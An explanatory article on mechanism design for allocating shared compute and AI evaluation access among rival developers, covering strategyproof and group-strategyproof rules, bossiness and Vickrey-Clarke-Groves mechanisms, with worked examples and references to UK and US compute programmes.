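# Sharing compute and evaluation access among AI developers: rules that withstand coalitions

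## What is being shared, and what truthful reporting means

Mechanism design, a branch of economics and computer science, studies collective decisions in which participants have private information and may have reasons to misstate it. In its standard allocation problem, several participants together want more of something than exists, and the operator dividing it can learn what each one needs only by asking. The operator follows a *rule* (also called a *mechanism*), a fixed procedure that turns the participants' answers into an allocation and, where money changes hands, payments. Each answer is called a *report*, whether or not it is true. Much of the theory is about which rules leave a participant with nothing to gain from a false report. A smaller part deals with participants who coordinate their false reports.

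Rival AI developers who share a supercomputer or queue for the same outside testers each know their own training plans, release dates and software, and have commercial reasons to keep this information from the others. Economists and computer scientists proved the theorems for abstract participants whose preferences take a stated form. Applying the theorems to AI developers is an interpretation of general theory, and it is only as reliable as the match between the assumed preferences and the real ones.

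*FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) studies a related case on real machines, treating the sharing of British research computing as a mechanism-design problem. Its users are mostly academics, so competition between companies plays no part, but the information problem is the same. Some users misreport to get priority. Others don't know how long their jobs will run and ask for extra time as insurance, so a false report need not be a lie. The definitions below assume that participants know their own needs exactly, which is an idealisation for anyone planning a large training run.

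### Three kinds of resource

The simplest resource to reason about is a pool that the operator can divide into shares of any size. Operators usually measure compute, the processing capacity for training and running AI models, in GPU hours. One GPU hour is one graphics processing unit working for one hour. The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a set of public supercomputers for academia, industry and the public sector. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists AIRR's two main machines as Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia superchips, and Dawn in Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel GPUs. If all these chips ran without a break for a year, they would deliver about 57 million GPU hours, counting the two types as equal.

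A pool usually contains several types of resource, since a job needs processors, memory, storage and bandwidth together. Zachariadis and colleagues write the capacity of a cluster as a list of amounts, $L = (L_1, \ldots, L_d)$, one for each type of resource, and give every job its own list of requirements. The combined requirements of the jobs running at any moment cannot exceed any entry of $L$. Which resource runs out first depends on the facility. JASMIN, a British data centre with roughly 55,000 processor cores, is short of storage, while DiRAC, which serves theoretical physics and astronomy, is short of processor time. A request for a share of the pool therefore contains several numbers, and a participant can misstate any of them.

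Other resources can't usefully be divided. For example, a developer might need 2,000 linked chips for six weeks to finish a model by a fixed date. Half the chips for the same period may be worth almost nothing to it. The operator then has to give one developer the cluster, or a block of time on it, and turn the others away. Places in a support programme are similar. In July 2026 the UK government's *Cloud access call* offered small and medium-sized companies about 20 awards of up to £400,000 in cloud credits. Awards could vary in size, but a company either won a place or did not.

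Evaluation access is the time and facilities of independent testers and auditors who examine AI models, often before release. It depends on specialist staff and secure premises as well as processors, so buying more chips relieves only part of the shortage. A pre-launch test is also much less useful if the testing slot falls after the launch. A developer asking for a slot would have to report details such as its planned release date and how far the new model goes beyond the last one. Outsiders can check very little of that in advance.

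### Who decides now, and on what information

*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes a government-commissioned evaluation of AIRR's first stage, which cost £250 million and supported 414 projects from 43 universities. Capacity met demand during the evaluation period. By the end of their work, the evaluators saw signs that it was starting to fall short, largely because a new class of user had arrived through Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund that also gives startups compute.

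Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that the fund received more than 200 applications in three months, for a total of over 67 million GPU hours. That is more than both AIRR machines could supply in a year of uninterrupted running, and these startups are only one group of users. The total is based on what the companies reported, and nobody outside them knows how many of those hours they needed.

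Applicants may face some pressure to overstate how much compute they need. The terms in Sovereign AI's *Procurement* allow up to 1 million GPU hours per startup and list a "material compute requirement" among four assessment criteria, so an applicant that reports a small need weakens its case. The June announcement, which doubled the compute available to startups, also cited the volume of requests. If requests help determine the size of the pool, applicants all benefit when they all ask for more. None of this proves that anyone exaggerated.

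Supply is set to grow, but probably not enough to resolve the question. Salmon reports a government commitment to make AIRR twenty times larger by 2030. The same article cites a forecast by the consultancy Technopolis that demand for AI compute will grow from 33–40 billion GPU hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031, roughly a thirtyfold rise. These growth figures shouldn't be subtracted from each other because they have different bases, with national programmes meeting only about 15 per cent of current UK demand for advanced compute.

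For researchers and companies outside the startup route, the main recent scheme is the *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026. It offered up to 8 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, and each project could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million. The full budget could cover 160 projects at the minimum request but only five at the maximum. Applicants score one another's proposals, and the operator sorts them into three tiers. The top tier gets compute first, the middle tier gets what remains, and a partial lottery decides between proposals when there is not enough. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, then makes the final decision with the business department, BIST.

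Reviewers give little scrutiny to the size of the request, which is in a part of the application form that they do not score. They do judge whether the applicant has used GPUs before and whether the research depends on getting more of them, but neither establishes how much compute the project needs. Subsidy law adds a second check for businesses. A medium-sized company doing experimental development may receive compute worth at most 35 per cent of its eligible project costs and must fund the rest itself; for a small company doing a feasibility study, the limit is 70 per cent. A business that inflates its request must therefore show more spending of its own. Academic applicants face no such limit. The ceiling of 1.4 million hours applies to each project, but an organisation may submit as many projects as it likes.

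The cloud call handled excess demand differently. Officials scored applications on national benefit, impact, the difference that support would make, and deliverability. If far too many companies applied, officials planned to filter them on national benefit and deliverability, then draw the winners by ballot. Once an applicant is in the ballot, nothing it reports can change its chances, which will be important later.

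In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) matches researchers with computing from public bodies and companies. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) counts over 800 research projects since the pilot began in 2024 and more than 25 private-sector partners. The agency is now setting up a permanent operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, as Kelley (2026) reported on 2 September in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. Applicants must justify the amount of computing they request by the nature of the proposal, its scientific significance and its computational needs, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Michael and Middelkoop's (2025) training slides, *Intro to National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, list resource estimates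 among common reasons for rejection.

Checking requests in this way is an alternative to designing a rule under which no one gains by lying, but it takes a lot of staff time. Operators told Zachariadis and colleagues that an allocation review takes about 60 to 100 person-hours. DiRAC assesses about 67 applications a round and judges the scientific merit and the computational justification of each one separately. The researchers conclude that this manual work, more than any lack of hardware, stops such schemes from growing. Checking would presumably be harder still among competing companies, which would have to show their plans to reviewers who might include their rivals.

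Much less is public about evaluation access. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, dated 5 May 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced agreements under which its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and some testing can take place in classified settings. The announcement does not cover which developer goes first when two want testing in the same month.

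Later news suggests that testing capacity is tight and the procedure unclear. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework in August for testing frontier models but had not published it. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the government's testing division as "tiny", without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried the same agency story and named the division as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a newer name for CAISI. It added that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

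Most of these arrangements consist only partly of rules. The lottery in the UK call is a rule, and so is a ceiling on requests. A final decision by officials is not, because nobody can work out in advance how a given report will affect it. A developer that wants a testing slot from the US government, for example, cannot tell whether reporting its release date truthfully would help or hurt it. We can determine whether truthful reporting benefits a participant only for the parts of a scheme that its operator has fixed and published.

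### A pool of 100 units

Suppose developers A, B and C share a pool of 100 units of compute. A can use 60 units, B can use 40 and C can use 20, and any unit beyond that is worthless to its holder. Their needs add up to 120, so at least one developer will get less than it can use. The operator doesn't know how much each developer can use, but it assumes that each developer $i$ prefers more compute up to some private amount $d_i$ and is indifferent to any extra. The *domain* is the set of preferences that participants could have under such an assumption.

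The obvious rule is to divide the pool in proportion to requests. If developer $i$ reports $r_i$, it receives

$$x_i = 100 \times \frac{r_i}{r_A + r_B + r_C}.$$

The table gives the outcome for several sets of reports. Its last column counts only the units that the developers can actually use.

| Reports by A, B, C | Units received by A, B, C | Units put to use |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 40, 20 (the truth) | 50, 33.3, 16.7 | 100 |
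| 90, 40, 20 | 60, 26.7, 13.3 | 100 |
| 180, 40, 20 | 75, 16.7, 8.3 | 85 |
| 200, 200, 200 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 86.7 |

If A asks for 90 instead of 60, it gets everything it needs and takes 10 units from the other two. B and C can then inflate their requests too, and nothing in the formula stops the escalation. The pool holds 100 and the needs come to 120, so at least one developer is always short, and a developer that is short can always get more by asking for more. An operator can impose a ceiling on requests, as the real schemes do. With a ceiling of 200, all three may well end up asking for 200, as in the last row. The reports then carry no information about needs, and the rule splits the pool equally.

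The operator could have chosen the equal split from the start and given each developer a third of the pool whatever it reports. Nobody then has a reason to lie. A rule is *strategyproof* if no single participant can ever do better by a false report, whatever the others report. In symbols, let $f$ be the rule and let $u_i$ be the value that participant $i$ puts on an allocation given its true need $d_i$. Then the rule is strategyproof if

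$$u_i\big(f(d_i, r_{-i})\big) \ge u_i\big(f(r_i', r_{-i})\big)$$

for every participant $i$, every need $d_i$ in the domain, every false report $r_i'$ and every combination $r_{-i}$ of reports by the others. The last condition is what makes the property so useful in practice. A developer can report truthfully without forming any view about what its rivals need or how honest they are.

The equal split passes this test, but it wastes compute. C receives 33.3 units and can use only 20, so 13.3 units sit idle while A and B are both short. Giving the idle units to A would help A without making C worse off. An allocation is *Pareto efficient* when no other feasible allocation makes some participant better off and none worse off. In this domain, where need exceeds supply, efficiency means that every unit goes to a developer that can use it.

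Efficiency has to be measured against true needs, but the operator sees only reports. In the third row of the table, A claimed to need 180 units and received 75, so the operator would believe that all 100 units were in use when 15 were actually idle. Not every lie causes waste. The second row is still Pareto efficient, and the only harm is that B and C have lost compute to a developer that exaggerated.

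It would be wrong to conclude that an operator must choose between honesty and efficiency. Suppose it puts the developers in a fixed order and lets each take what it reports needing from whatever is left. A takes 60, B takes 40, and C gets nothing. This rule is strategyproof, because a larger request brings a developer only units that it cannot use, and it is efficient, because every unit is in use. C will hardly call it fair. (Zachariadis and colleagues found no agreed definition of fairness among the operators and funders they consulted, who variously invoked merit, financial contribution, equal access and national priorities.)

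The result also depends on the domain, meaning the set of preferences that developers are allowed to have. If A would rather see compute stand idle than see B train on it, A can go first, report a need of 100 and leave its rivals with nothing. The rule and the amounts that each developer can use have not changed, but the rule is no longer strategyproof. A claim that a rule is strategyproof is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which preferences are allowed. Competing developers could plausibly want to hold each other back.

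### Scores as reports in the UK's peer review

The review process behind AIRR is a real rule designed with lying in mind. The reports are the scores that applicants give one another's proposals, and an applicant could rise in the ranking by marking down its competitors. UKRI's *Distributed Peer Review* (2025), written for an earlier AIRR route, addresses this by dividing applicants into two groups. Each applicant scores about five proposals, all from the other group. The 2026 open access call also gives every review pool its own share of the compute, so reviewers never compete for the same hours as the applicants they score.

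For scores, the design is strategyproof for a single applicant for the same reason as the equal split, because the applicant's own result does not depend on what it reports. But this also means that an applicant gains nothing by scoring carefully, so UKRI adds penalties. An applicant who misses the review deadline automatically loses its own application, and under the *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* of June 2026, so does one who gives consistently poor or unsubstantiated scores.

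Two applicants, one from each group, can improve their rankings by acting together if each happens to receive the other's proposal. They can agree to exchange top marks, and neither loses anything by it because the marks they award affect only the other group's ranking. In the rules for a fellowship scheme that uses the same kind of review, UKRI (2025) explicitly guards against this with an allocation algorithm that avoids pairs and triads of applicants who review one another. The AIRR rules from the same year mention the separate pools and a bar on applicants from one institution reviewing each other, but not the algorithm. Those safeguards are listed only as examples, so UKRI may use the algorithm there as well.

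## Choosing which coalitions the rule must withstand

Two applicants who swap top marks in UKRI's peer review can both rise in the ranking. A joint lie can also help one participant while leaving its partner no better or worse off. Economists have two standard definitions of resistance to coalitions, and only one of them counts this one-sided help as a failure of the rule.

A *coalition* is any set of participants that choose their reports together, even if some of them report truthfully. A rule is *weakly group-strategyproof* if no coalition can misreport so that every member is strictly better off. It is *strongly group-strategyproof* if no coalition can misreport so that at least one member is better off and none is worse off.

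In symbols, let $S$ be a coalition, $d_S$ the true needs of its members, $r_S'$ their joint false report and $r_{-S}$ the reports of everyone else. What member $i$ gains from the lie is

$$g_i = u_i\big(f(r_S', r_{-S})\big) - u_i\big(f(d_S, r_{-S})\big).$$

A rule meets the weak standard if no coalition can tell a lie that gives every member $g_i > 0$. It meets the strong standard if no coalition can tell a lie that gives every member $g_i \ge 0$ and at least one member $g_i > 0$. Both standards must hold for every coalition, all true needs in the domain and any reports from outsiders.

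If every member of a coalition gains strictly, at least one gains and none loses, so a strongly group-strategyproof rule is also weakly group-strategyproof. A weakly group-strategyproof rule is also strategyproof, because a single participant counts as a coalition of one.

Authors often drop the qualifier, so "group strategy-proof" can mean either standard. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026), in *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, use it for the weak standard, under which no coalition can lie in a way that benefits every member. De, Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference*, use it for the strong one. In voting the difference often doesn't matter. If voters are never indifferent between two results, any lie that changes the result leaves each coalition member strictly better or strictly worse off, so the two definitions coincide.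 The distinction is essential with private goods, as Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2017) note in *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour*. A developer's own share of compute can stay the same while a rival's changes, so indifference is common. Anyone relying on a theorem about "group strategy-proof" rules should check which definition it uses.

### A strategyproof rule that two developers can beat

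Strategyproofness alone doesn't protect a rule against coalitions, even by the weak standard. Suppose developers P, Q and R share a testing facility and must agree on its daily opening hours. Each reports its ideal hours, and the operator adopts the median opening and closing times.

| Developer | Ideal hours | Report in the joint lie |
|---|---|---|
| P | 9 to 16 | 9 to 18 |
| Q | 10 to 18 | 9 to 18 |
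| R | 12 to 14 | 12 to 14 |
| **Resulting hours** | **10 to 16** | **9 to 18** |

P cares three times as much about the opening hour as about the closing hour. Under truthful reports the facility opens an hour too late for P, which P counts as a loss of 3. When P and Q both lie, it closes two hours too late for P, a loss of only 2. Q gives both hours equal weight, and its loss falls from 2 to 1. P and Q are both better off, and R is worse off. Neither P nor Q could have gained by lying alone, because P's false closing time moves the close away from what P wants and helps Q, while Q's false opening time moves the opening away from what Q wants and helps P.

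*Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (Yu, 2026) analyses this kind of choice. With an odd number of participants, the median rule is the only strategyproof rule that is efficient and treats all participants alike. Yu then imposes the weak group standard, which the median rule fails. The rules that meet it either fix one end of the interval in advance or depend on a single participant's report. Even the weak standard can therefore exclude desirable rules, though how much it excludes depends on what the participants are choosing.

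### One compute block, three bidders

An auction for a single block of compute shows how the weak standard differs from the strong one. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose that A values the block at 100, B at 90 and C at 40 (invented figures again). If all three bid their true values, A wins, pays 90 and gains 10. B and C pay nothing and gain nothing.

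No developer can do better by lying on its own. A's bid affects whether A wins but not what A pays, so any bid above 90 gives the same result and any bid below 90 loses the block. B would have to bid more than 100 to win, and would then pay 100 for something worth 90 to it. C would lose even more by outbidding A. The same reasoning works for any values and any bids by the others, so the auction is strategyproof.

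The auction is weakly group-strategyproof, meaning that no coalition can make all its members strictly better off by bidding untruthfully. Only one developer can win the block, and every loser gets zero. Truthful bidding never gives anyone less than zero, so a member that loses can't be strictly better off than it would have been under truthful bidding. A coalition whose members all gain strictly could therefore have only one member, and a single developer can't gain by lying.

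If B bids zero, A still wins but pays C's bid of 40, now the second-highest, instead of 90. A's gain rises from 10 to 60, while B gets nothing, as before. One member of the coalition is better off and none is worse off, so the auction fails the strong standard. If C also bids zero, A gets the block for free. The operator receives 50 less in the first case and 90 less in the second, but the definitions cover only the participants. Economists call a rule *bossy* if a participant can change what another receives without changing what it receives itself, as B does here by lowering A's price.

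An auction that the US Federal Communications Commission completed in 2017 had the same weakness. The commission bought broadcast rights from television stations for about $10.1 billion. It offered stations prices that fell round by round, and a station could leave whenever its price dropped. Milgrom and Segal, who had advised on the design, prove in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* (2020) that auctions of this type are weakly group-strategyproof when each bidder has one thing to sell. They consider the first coalition member to depart from truthful bidding. That member either leaves while the offer still exceeds its value or stays in after the offer has fallen below it, and neither can make it strictly better off than bidding truthfully. In the abstract, they call the auctions "group-strategy-proof" without qualification, but they add in a footnote that the strong version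 fails. Because losing bids determine the winners' prices, a station that is going to lose anyway can raise what a winner receives.

### Pareto comparisons inside a coalition and across everyone

The strong standard counts a lie as a successful manipulation if it leaves at least one member of the coalition better off and none worse off, however much outsiders lose. This is a Pareto comparison among the coalition's members only. It is easy to confuse with Pareto efficiency, which compares allocations for all participants and does not concern lying.

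When the coalition contains everyone, however, the two comparisons coincide. Let $f(d)$ be the outcome of a strongly group-strategyproof rule when all participants report their true needs $d$. Suppose that some other reports $r'$ lead to an outcome $y = f(r')$ that makes at least one participant better off than $f(d)$ and none worse off. The participants could then jointly submit $r'$, a manipulation that the strong standard rules out, so no such $y$ exists. Therefore $f(d)$ is never Pareto-dominated by another outcome in the rule's *range*, the set of outcomes it can produce.

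The argument in reverse also explains why the second-price auction fails. The auction can produce both "A wins and pays 40" and "A wins and pays 90", and the first outcome Pareto-dominates the second among the three developers.

For weakly group-strategyproof rules, the same argument shows only that no outcome in the range is strictly better for every participant. Barberà and colleagues call this weak efficiency and distinguish it from strong efficiency. It is nearly useless for dividing compute. An equal split of the 100-unit pool gives C more than it can use, so no other allocation could make C strictly better off, and the split is weakly efficient even though some units sit idle.

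De and colleagues construct a rule that passes the weak standard but still misses an obvious improvement among the levels it can select. A group must choose a level between 0 and 1 for some shared good. If participant 1 has a favourite level, the rule selects it. If participant 1 is indifferent, participant 2 chooses, but only 0 or 1. Suppose participant 2 wants 0.5 and prefers 1 to 0, while everyone else is indifferent. The rule selects 1, although 0.5 would be better for participant 2 and no worse for anyone else. Participant 1 could fix this by pretending that 0.5 is its favourite. The weak standard does not count this lie as a violation because participant 1, being indifferent, gains nothing from it.

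### Why passing the strong standard is not enough

The words "in its range" matter here, as the equal split shows. It is a *constant rule*, which produces the same allocation whatever the participants report. It satisfies the strong standard trivially, because no coalition can change the allocation through its reports. That allocation is the only one in the rule's range, so nothing else in the range can dominate it, but the better allocations lie outside. *Collusion-proof and Fair Auctions* (Hagen, 2019) gives the equivalent for auctions, a rule that never assigns the good and never charges anyone.

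The useful question is therefore whether a rule can meet the strong standard, be efficient among all feasible allocations rather than just those in its range, and treat participants fairly. Without the fairness requirement, this is sometimes possible. For example, letting developers draw on the pool in a fixed order is efficient and meets the strong standard. A developer can leave more for a later one only by taking less than it can use, so no coalition can help one member without hurting another.

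Fairness can be harder to achieve than resistance to coalitions. Hagen studies the sale of a single good and requires only that participants who value it equally end up equally well off. Offering the good to one chosen participant at a fixed price meets the strong standard but not this condition. Apart from trivial rules such as never selling, rules that meet both exist only if there is a highest possible value and a gap between it and all the others.

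Suppose a block can be worth only 40, 90 or 100 to a developer. Hagen's construction sells it only if someone reports 100, charges the winner a price between 90 and 100 (say 95) and pays each loser 5. Everyone then gains 5. A developer that values the block at 90 but claims 100 would pay 95 and lose 5. The rule is fair and withstands coalitions, but the block goes unused whenever nobody values it at 100. If the values can be any number in an interval, no such rule exists.

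When there are several indivisible items, the strong standard can rule out efficiency even without a fairness requirement. Shah and Verma (2026), in *Fair Division Under Boolean Valuations*, consider participants who find a bundle of items either acceptable or not. They cite earlier work showing that no deterministic rule for this setting is both strongly group-strategyproof and Pareto efficient, but they find an efficient rule that meets the weak standard. It satisfies as many participants as possible, then gives the satisfied ones as few items as it can, and breaks remaining ties in an order fixed in advance.

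### When to ask for which

Since the strong standard excludes so many rules, an operator should demand it only if it expects participants to help one another without gaining anything themselves. In the auction this is quite plausible. B is going to lose anyway, and nobody can prove that the block was worth 90 to it. If A and B share an investor, or if B hopes for a similar favour next time, B has some reason to bid zero and loses nothing by doing so. Whatever C bids, B's zero bid can only lower A's price, provided B is right that A values the block more.

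The weak standard is a reasonable demand when joining a coalition has some downside. An applicant that risks a penalty for unsubstantiated scores, as in UKRI's peer review, presumably won't lie for a rival when it has nothing to gain. Even a small expected penalty leaves a helper that would otherwise break even worse off, and a lie that makes a member worse off doesn't violate the strong standard either. This reasoning assumes that members can't compensate each other. In the auction, A saves 50 and could easily pay B to take part, and such side payments remove much of the protection the weak standard provides.

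An operator can also limit the size of the coalitions it guards against. A rule is *pairwise strategyproof* if no coalition of one or two participants can misreport so that one gains and none loses. De and colleagues defend this standard partly by arguing that two participants can coordinate much more easily than a large group can. The standard is stronger than strategyproofness and weaker than the strong group standard. The auction shows that a rule can meet the weak group standard without being pairwise strategyproof.

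| Standard | Coalitions considered | Lie that counts as a failure | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategyproof | One participant | The liar gains | Passes |
| Weakly group-strategyproof | Any size | Every member gains | Passes |
| Pairwise strategyproof | One or two | One gains, none loses | Fails |
| Strongly group-strategyproof | Any size | One gains, none loses | Fails |

In some settings, if no pair of participants can profit by lying, no coalition of any size can. In *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms*, Root and Ahn (2020) credit Alva with this result for participants who each receive one object, are never indifferent between two objects and don't care what the others get. De and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for their choice of a shared level, provided there are at least three participants and every level is attainable. Neither result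 covers the pool of compute, where developers are indifferent to units beyond their need and each receives its own share.

For some values, a lie can need more than two participants. If C also valued the block at 90, B could not lower A's price alone, because C's bid would keep it at 90. *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium* (2019) notes that when bidders tie for second place, the price falls only if all of them lower their bids together. The auction is still vulnerable to pairs, because an operator can't count on a tie.

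All these standards count a joint lie as a failure if it works for some reports by the outsiders, even if the coalition could not know that those were the reports. The success of P and Q's lie, for instance, depended on R's report. Had R wanted the facility to open at 9:30, the same lie would have left P worse off. Arribillaga and colleagues consider voting rules and count a lie only if the coalition can recognise it as profitable from the set of results each joint report leaves possible. If a rule always elects the option that more than half the voters rank first, when there is one, no coalition of less than half the voters has such a lie. With an odd number of voters, and at least three voters and three options, the smallest coalition that has one is a bare majority.

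## Testing a truthful rule against groups

An operator can check a strategyproof rule for vulnerability to coalitions in two ways. The first is to change one participant's report at a time and see whether anyone else's allocation changes while the reporter's own stays the same. If so, that participant may be able to help others without hurting itself. If the rule involves payments, the operator can also check whether participants' reports reduce each other's payments. A rule can pass both checks and still be vulnerable. The median rule for opening hours would pass, since it charges nobody and gives everyone the same hours, yet P and Q can manipulate it together. To rule out successful coalitions, the operator needs a theorem that applies to the participants' preferences.

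### Help that costs the helper nothing

Suppose an operator has three blocks of cluster time, in spring, summer and autumn, and gives one each to developers A, B and C. A picks first. If A ranks summer above autumn, B picks next, and otherwise C does. All three want spring most. B and C prefer summer to autumn, while A would rather have autumn if it couldn't have spring. (The developers are invented. Pycia and Ünver (2022), in *Arrovian Efficiency and Auditability in Discrete Mechanism Design*, use the same rule to assign houses.)

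| A's reported ranking | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring, autumn, summer (the truth) | Spring | Autumn | Summer |
| Spring, summer, autumn | Spring | Summer | Autumn |

No developer gains by lying alone. A gets its favourite block however it ranks the other two, and B and C each get the best remaining block at their turn and can't influence who picks next. The allocation is also Pareto efficient, as it always is when participants with strict preferences pick in turn. But A can move summer up its ranking, which gives B the summer block and leaves A no worse off, so the rule fails the strong standard. It passes the weak one because A already gets its favourite block and can't strictly gain, and B and C can't change the order without A.

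Like the second-price auction, this rule is bossy. A rule is *non-bossy* if no participant ever has such free influence over what another receives. If $f_i$ is what participant $i$ receives, the condition is

$$f_i(r_i, r_{-i}) = f_i(r_i', r_{-i}) \;\Rightarrow\; f(r_i, r_{-i}) = f(r_i', r_{-i})$$

for every participant, every pair of its reports and all reports by the others. Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein introduced it in 1981. An operator could easily violate it by accident, for example by using the unused part of A's ranking to break a tie between B and C. The repair here is to fix the order of B and C before anyone reports, by lot if necessary. A's report then affects the others only through the block that A takes.

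### Why checking one report at a time can be enough

Pycia and Ünver prove that a rule is strongly group-strategyproof exactly when it is strategyproof and non-bossy. The theorem requires that there be finitely many outcomes and no payments, and that participants be able to rank the things they might receive in any strict order. Pápai and Takamiya had earlier proved versions for assigning houses.

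One direction of the proof is short. Suppose A can change B's block without changing its own. B strictly prefers one of the two results, so whenever truthful reports produce the other, A and B can lie together in a way that helps B and leaves A no worse off.

The proof of the other direction uses *Maskin monotonicity*, which requires the outcome to stay the same if reports change only in such a way that nothing overtakes it in anyone's ranking. Suppose one participant changes its report in this way and receives a different block. If it preferred the new block under its old ranking, it could have gained by lying. If it preferred the old block, it still does under the new ranking, so it could gain by going back to the old report. Strategyproofness rules out both cases, so the participant's own block must stay the same. By non-bossiness, everyone else's block also stays the same, and the same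 argument applies to each remaining participant in turn.

Suppose that a coalition's lie changes the allocation from the truthful $x$ to $y$, and that some member gains while none loses. In a third set of reports, each member ranks its block under $y$ first and its block under $x$ next. Every member already liked $y$ at least as much as $x$, so nothing ranks above $x$ that didn't do at least as well in the truthful reports, and the outcome must still be $x$. Compared with the lie, nothing new ranks above $y$, which is now at the top, so the outcome must be $y$. The outcome can't be both, so no such lie exists.

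This means the test needs far fewer comparisons. Three developers can rank three blocks in 216 ways. For each of these, there are 15 ways to change a single developer's ranking, which makes 3,240 comparisons. Checking every joint change would take 46,440. The theorem also helps explain why checking pairs was enough in the result that Root and Ahn credit to Alva. A strategyproof rule that fails the strong standard must be bossy, and a bossy rule always lets some pair gain by lying.

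Non-bossiness also makes a rule easier to audit when rivals don't want to disclose their plans. Pycia and Ünver call a rule *auditable* if a challenger can disprove a false outcome by asking how participants compare it with just one alternative. In their setting, a strategyproof rule is auditable exactly when it is non-bossy. The seasonal rule also fails this test. Whichever ranking A submits, A is indifferent between the allocations in the table's first two rows, B prefers the second and C prefers the first. An auditor who knows only those comparisons can't tell which allocation the rule should have produced.

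The result depends on the assumption about preferences. Any rule for a common choice is non-bossy when participants have strict preferences, since everyone receives the same outcome. The median rule for opening hours is therefore both strategyproof and non-bossy, yet P and Q can still manipulate it together. The argument fails at the third set of reports. P would have to rank 9 to 18 first and 10 to 16 second, but no report in the domain does this, because a developer whose ideal is 9 to 18 and whose losses add up over the two ends must prefer 10 to 18 over 10 to 16.

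Indifference also causes problems, including for top trading cycles, a well-known rule for exchanging whole blocks. The theorem doesn't cover a divisible pool in which developers don't care about units beyond their need, so rules such as dominant resource fairness need separate proofs.

### Members who shield each other from payments

With payments, a coalition can do better than one-sided favours. Suppose A, B and C are deciding whether to build a common testing site. After its share of the cost, the site is worth +10 to A, +10 to B and −50 to C (invented figures). The *pivotal mechanism* adds up the reported values and approves the project if the sum is positive. A participant is *pivotal* if its report reverses the decision that the others' reports would have produced, and it then pays the amount by which the reversal hurts them:

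$$t_i = \Big|\sum_{j \ne i} r_j\Big| \text{ if } i \text{ is pivotal, and } t_i = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The mechanism belongs to the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves family, as does the second-price auction. The operator keeps the payments.

| Reports by A, B, C | Sum | Decision | Payments by A, B, C | Net result for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, −50 (the truth) | −30 | Reject | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 0, −20 |
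| 60, 10, −50 | 20 | Approve | 40, 0, 0 | −30, 10, −50 |
| 60, 60, −50 | 70 | Approve | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 10, −50 |
| 45, 45, −50 | 40 | Approve | 5, 5, 0 | 5, 5, −50 |

A alone can get the project approved by reporting 60. But the reports of B and C add up to −40, so A is pivotal and pays 40 for something worth 10 to it. If B also reports 60, the reports of B and C add up to +10, so A is no longer pivotal and pays nothing. The same is true of B. A and B each gain 10, and the operator approves the project despite C's objection, which leaves the three developers worse off by 30 in total.

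A and B can both gain from this lie without side payments, so the rule fails even the weak standard. A can't gain by lying alone because A's payment depends on the others' reports, but B is one of the others, so A and B can lower each other's payments. In the second-price auction, only the winner could benefit from a lower price, so the bidder who helped gained nothing. Here both A and B benefit from the project, and both pay less for it.

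The plan doesn't depend on exact figures. If C reports −50, A and B each gain when the other reports more than 40. Uncertainty about C's report is a weaker defence than it may seem. If A and B each reported 60 and C turned out to report −80, they would each pay 20 and regret the plan. They could avoid this by reporting 1,000 each, since exaggerating more doesn't increase their payments.

A and B have to trust each other. Suppose A reports 60 and B breaks its promise and reports 10. B still gains 10, while A loses 30. Under any strategyproof rule, a coalition member does at least as well by reporting truthfully, whatever its partners report, so the rule itself never gives a member a reason to keep its promise. This probably provides some protection against collusion between strangers, but the protection is weak against developers with a common investor or a contract. Le Breton and Zaporozhets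 (2007), in *On the Equivalence of Coalitional and Individual Strategy-Proofness Properties*, acknowledge that the standard definition of coalitional strategy-proofness is demanding because it doesn't require the deviating coalition to be credible.

The same problem can arise with other figures. Barberà and colleagues name the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms as a well-known family that groups can manipulate, though individuals can't. A majority vote on the site would withstand coalitions, but it would approve the project if everyone voted truthfully, even though C loses far more than A and B gain, because votes don't measure the size of gains and losses.

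### When individual truthfulness is enough

For some kinds of preferences, every strategyproof rule also withstands coalitions, at least by the weak standard. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2010) showed in *Individual versus group strategy-proofness* that a condition they call *sequential inclusion* guarantees this for common choices.

Suppose A and B must agree on a joint testing period of one to six weeks. Their preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning each has an ideal length and likes other lengths less the further they are from it in either direction.

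| Developer | Ranking of lengths in weeks, best first |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 1, 4, 5, 6 |
| B | 4, 3, 5, 2, 6, 1 |

If a strategyproof rule chooses five weeks when A and B are both truthful, they can't lie together to get three weeks, which both prefer. If A switched to its lie first while B stayed truthful, the result would have to be five or six weeks, because A can't gain by lying alone and those are the only outcomes it likes no better than five. B prefers three weeks to either, and could get three by switching to its own part of the lie. B would then gain from its own lie, which contradicts strategyproofness.

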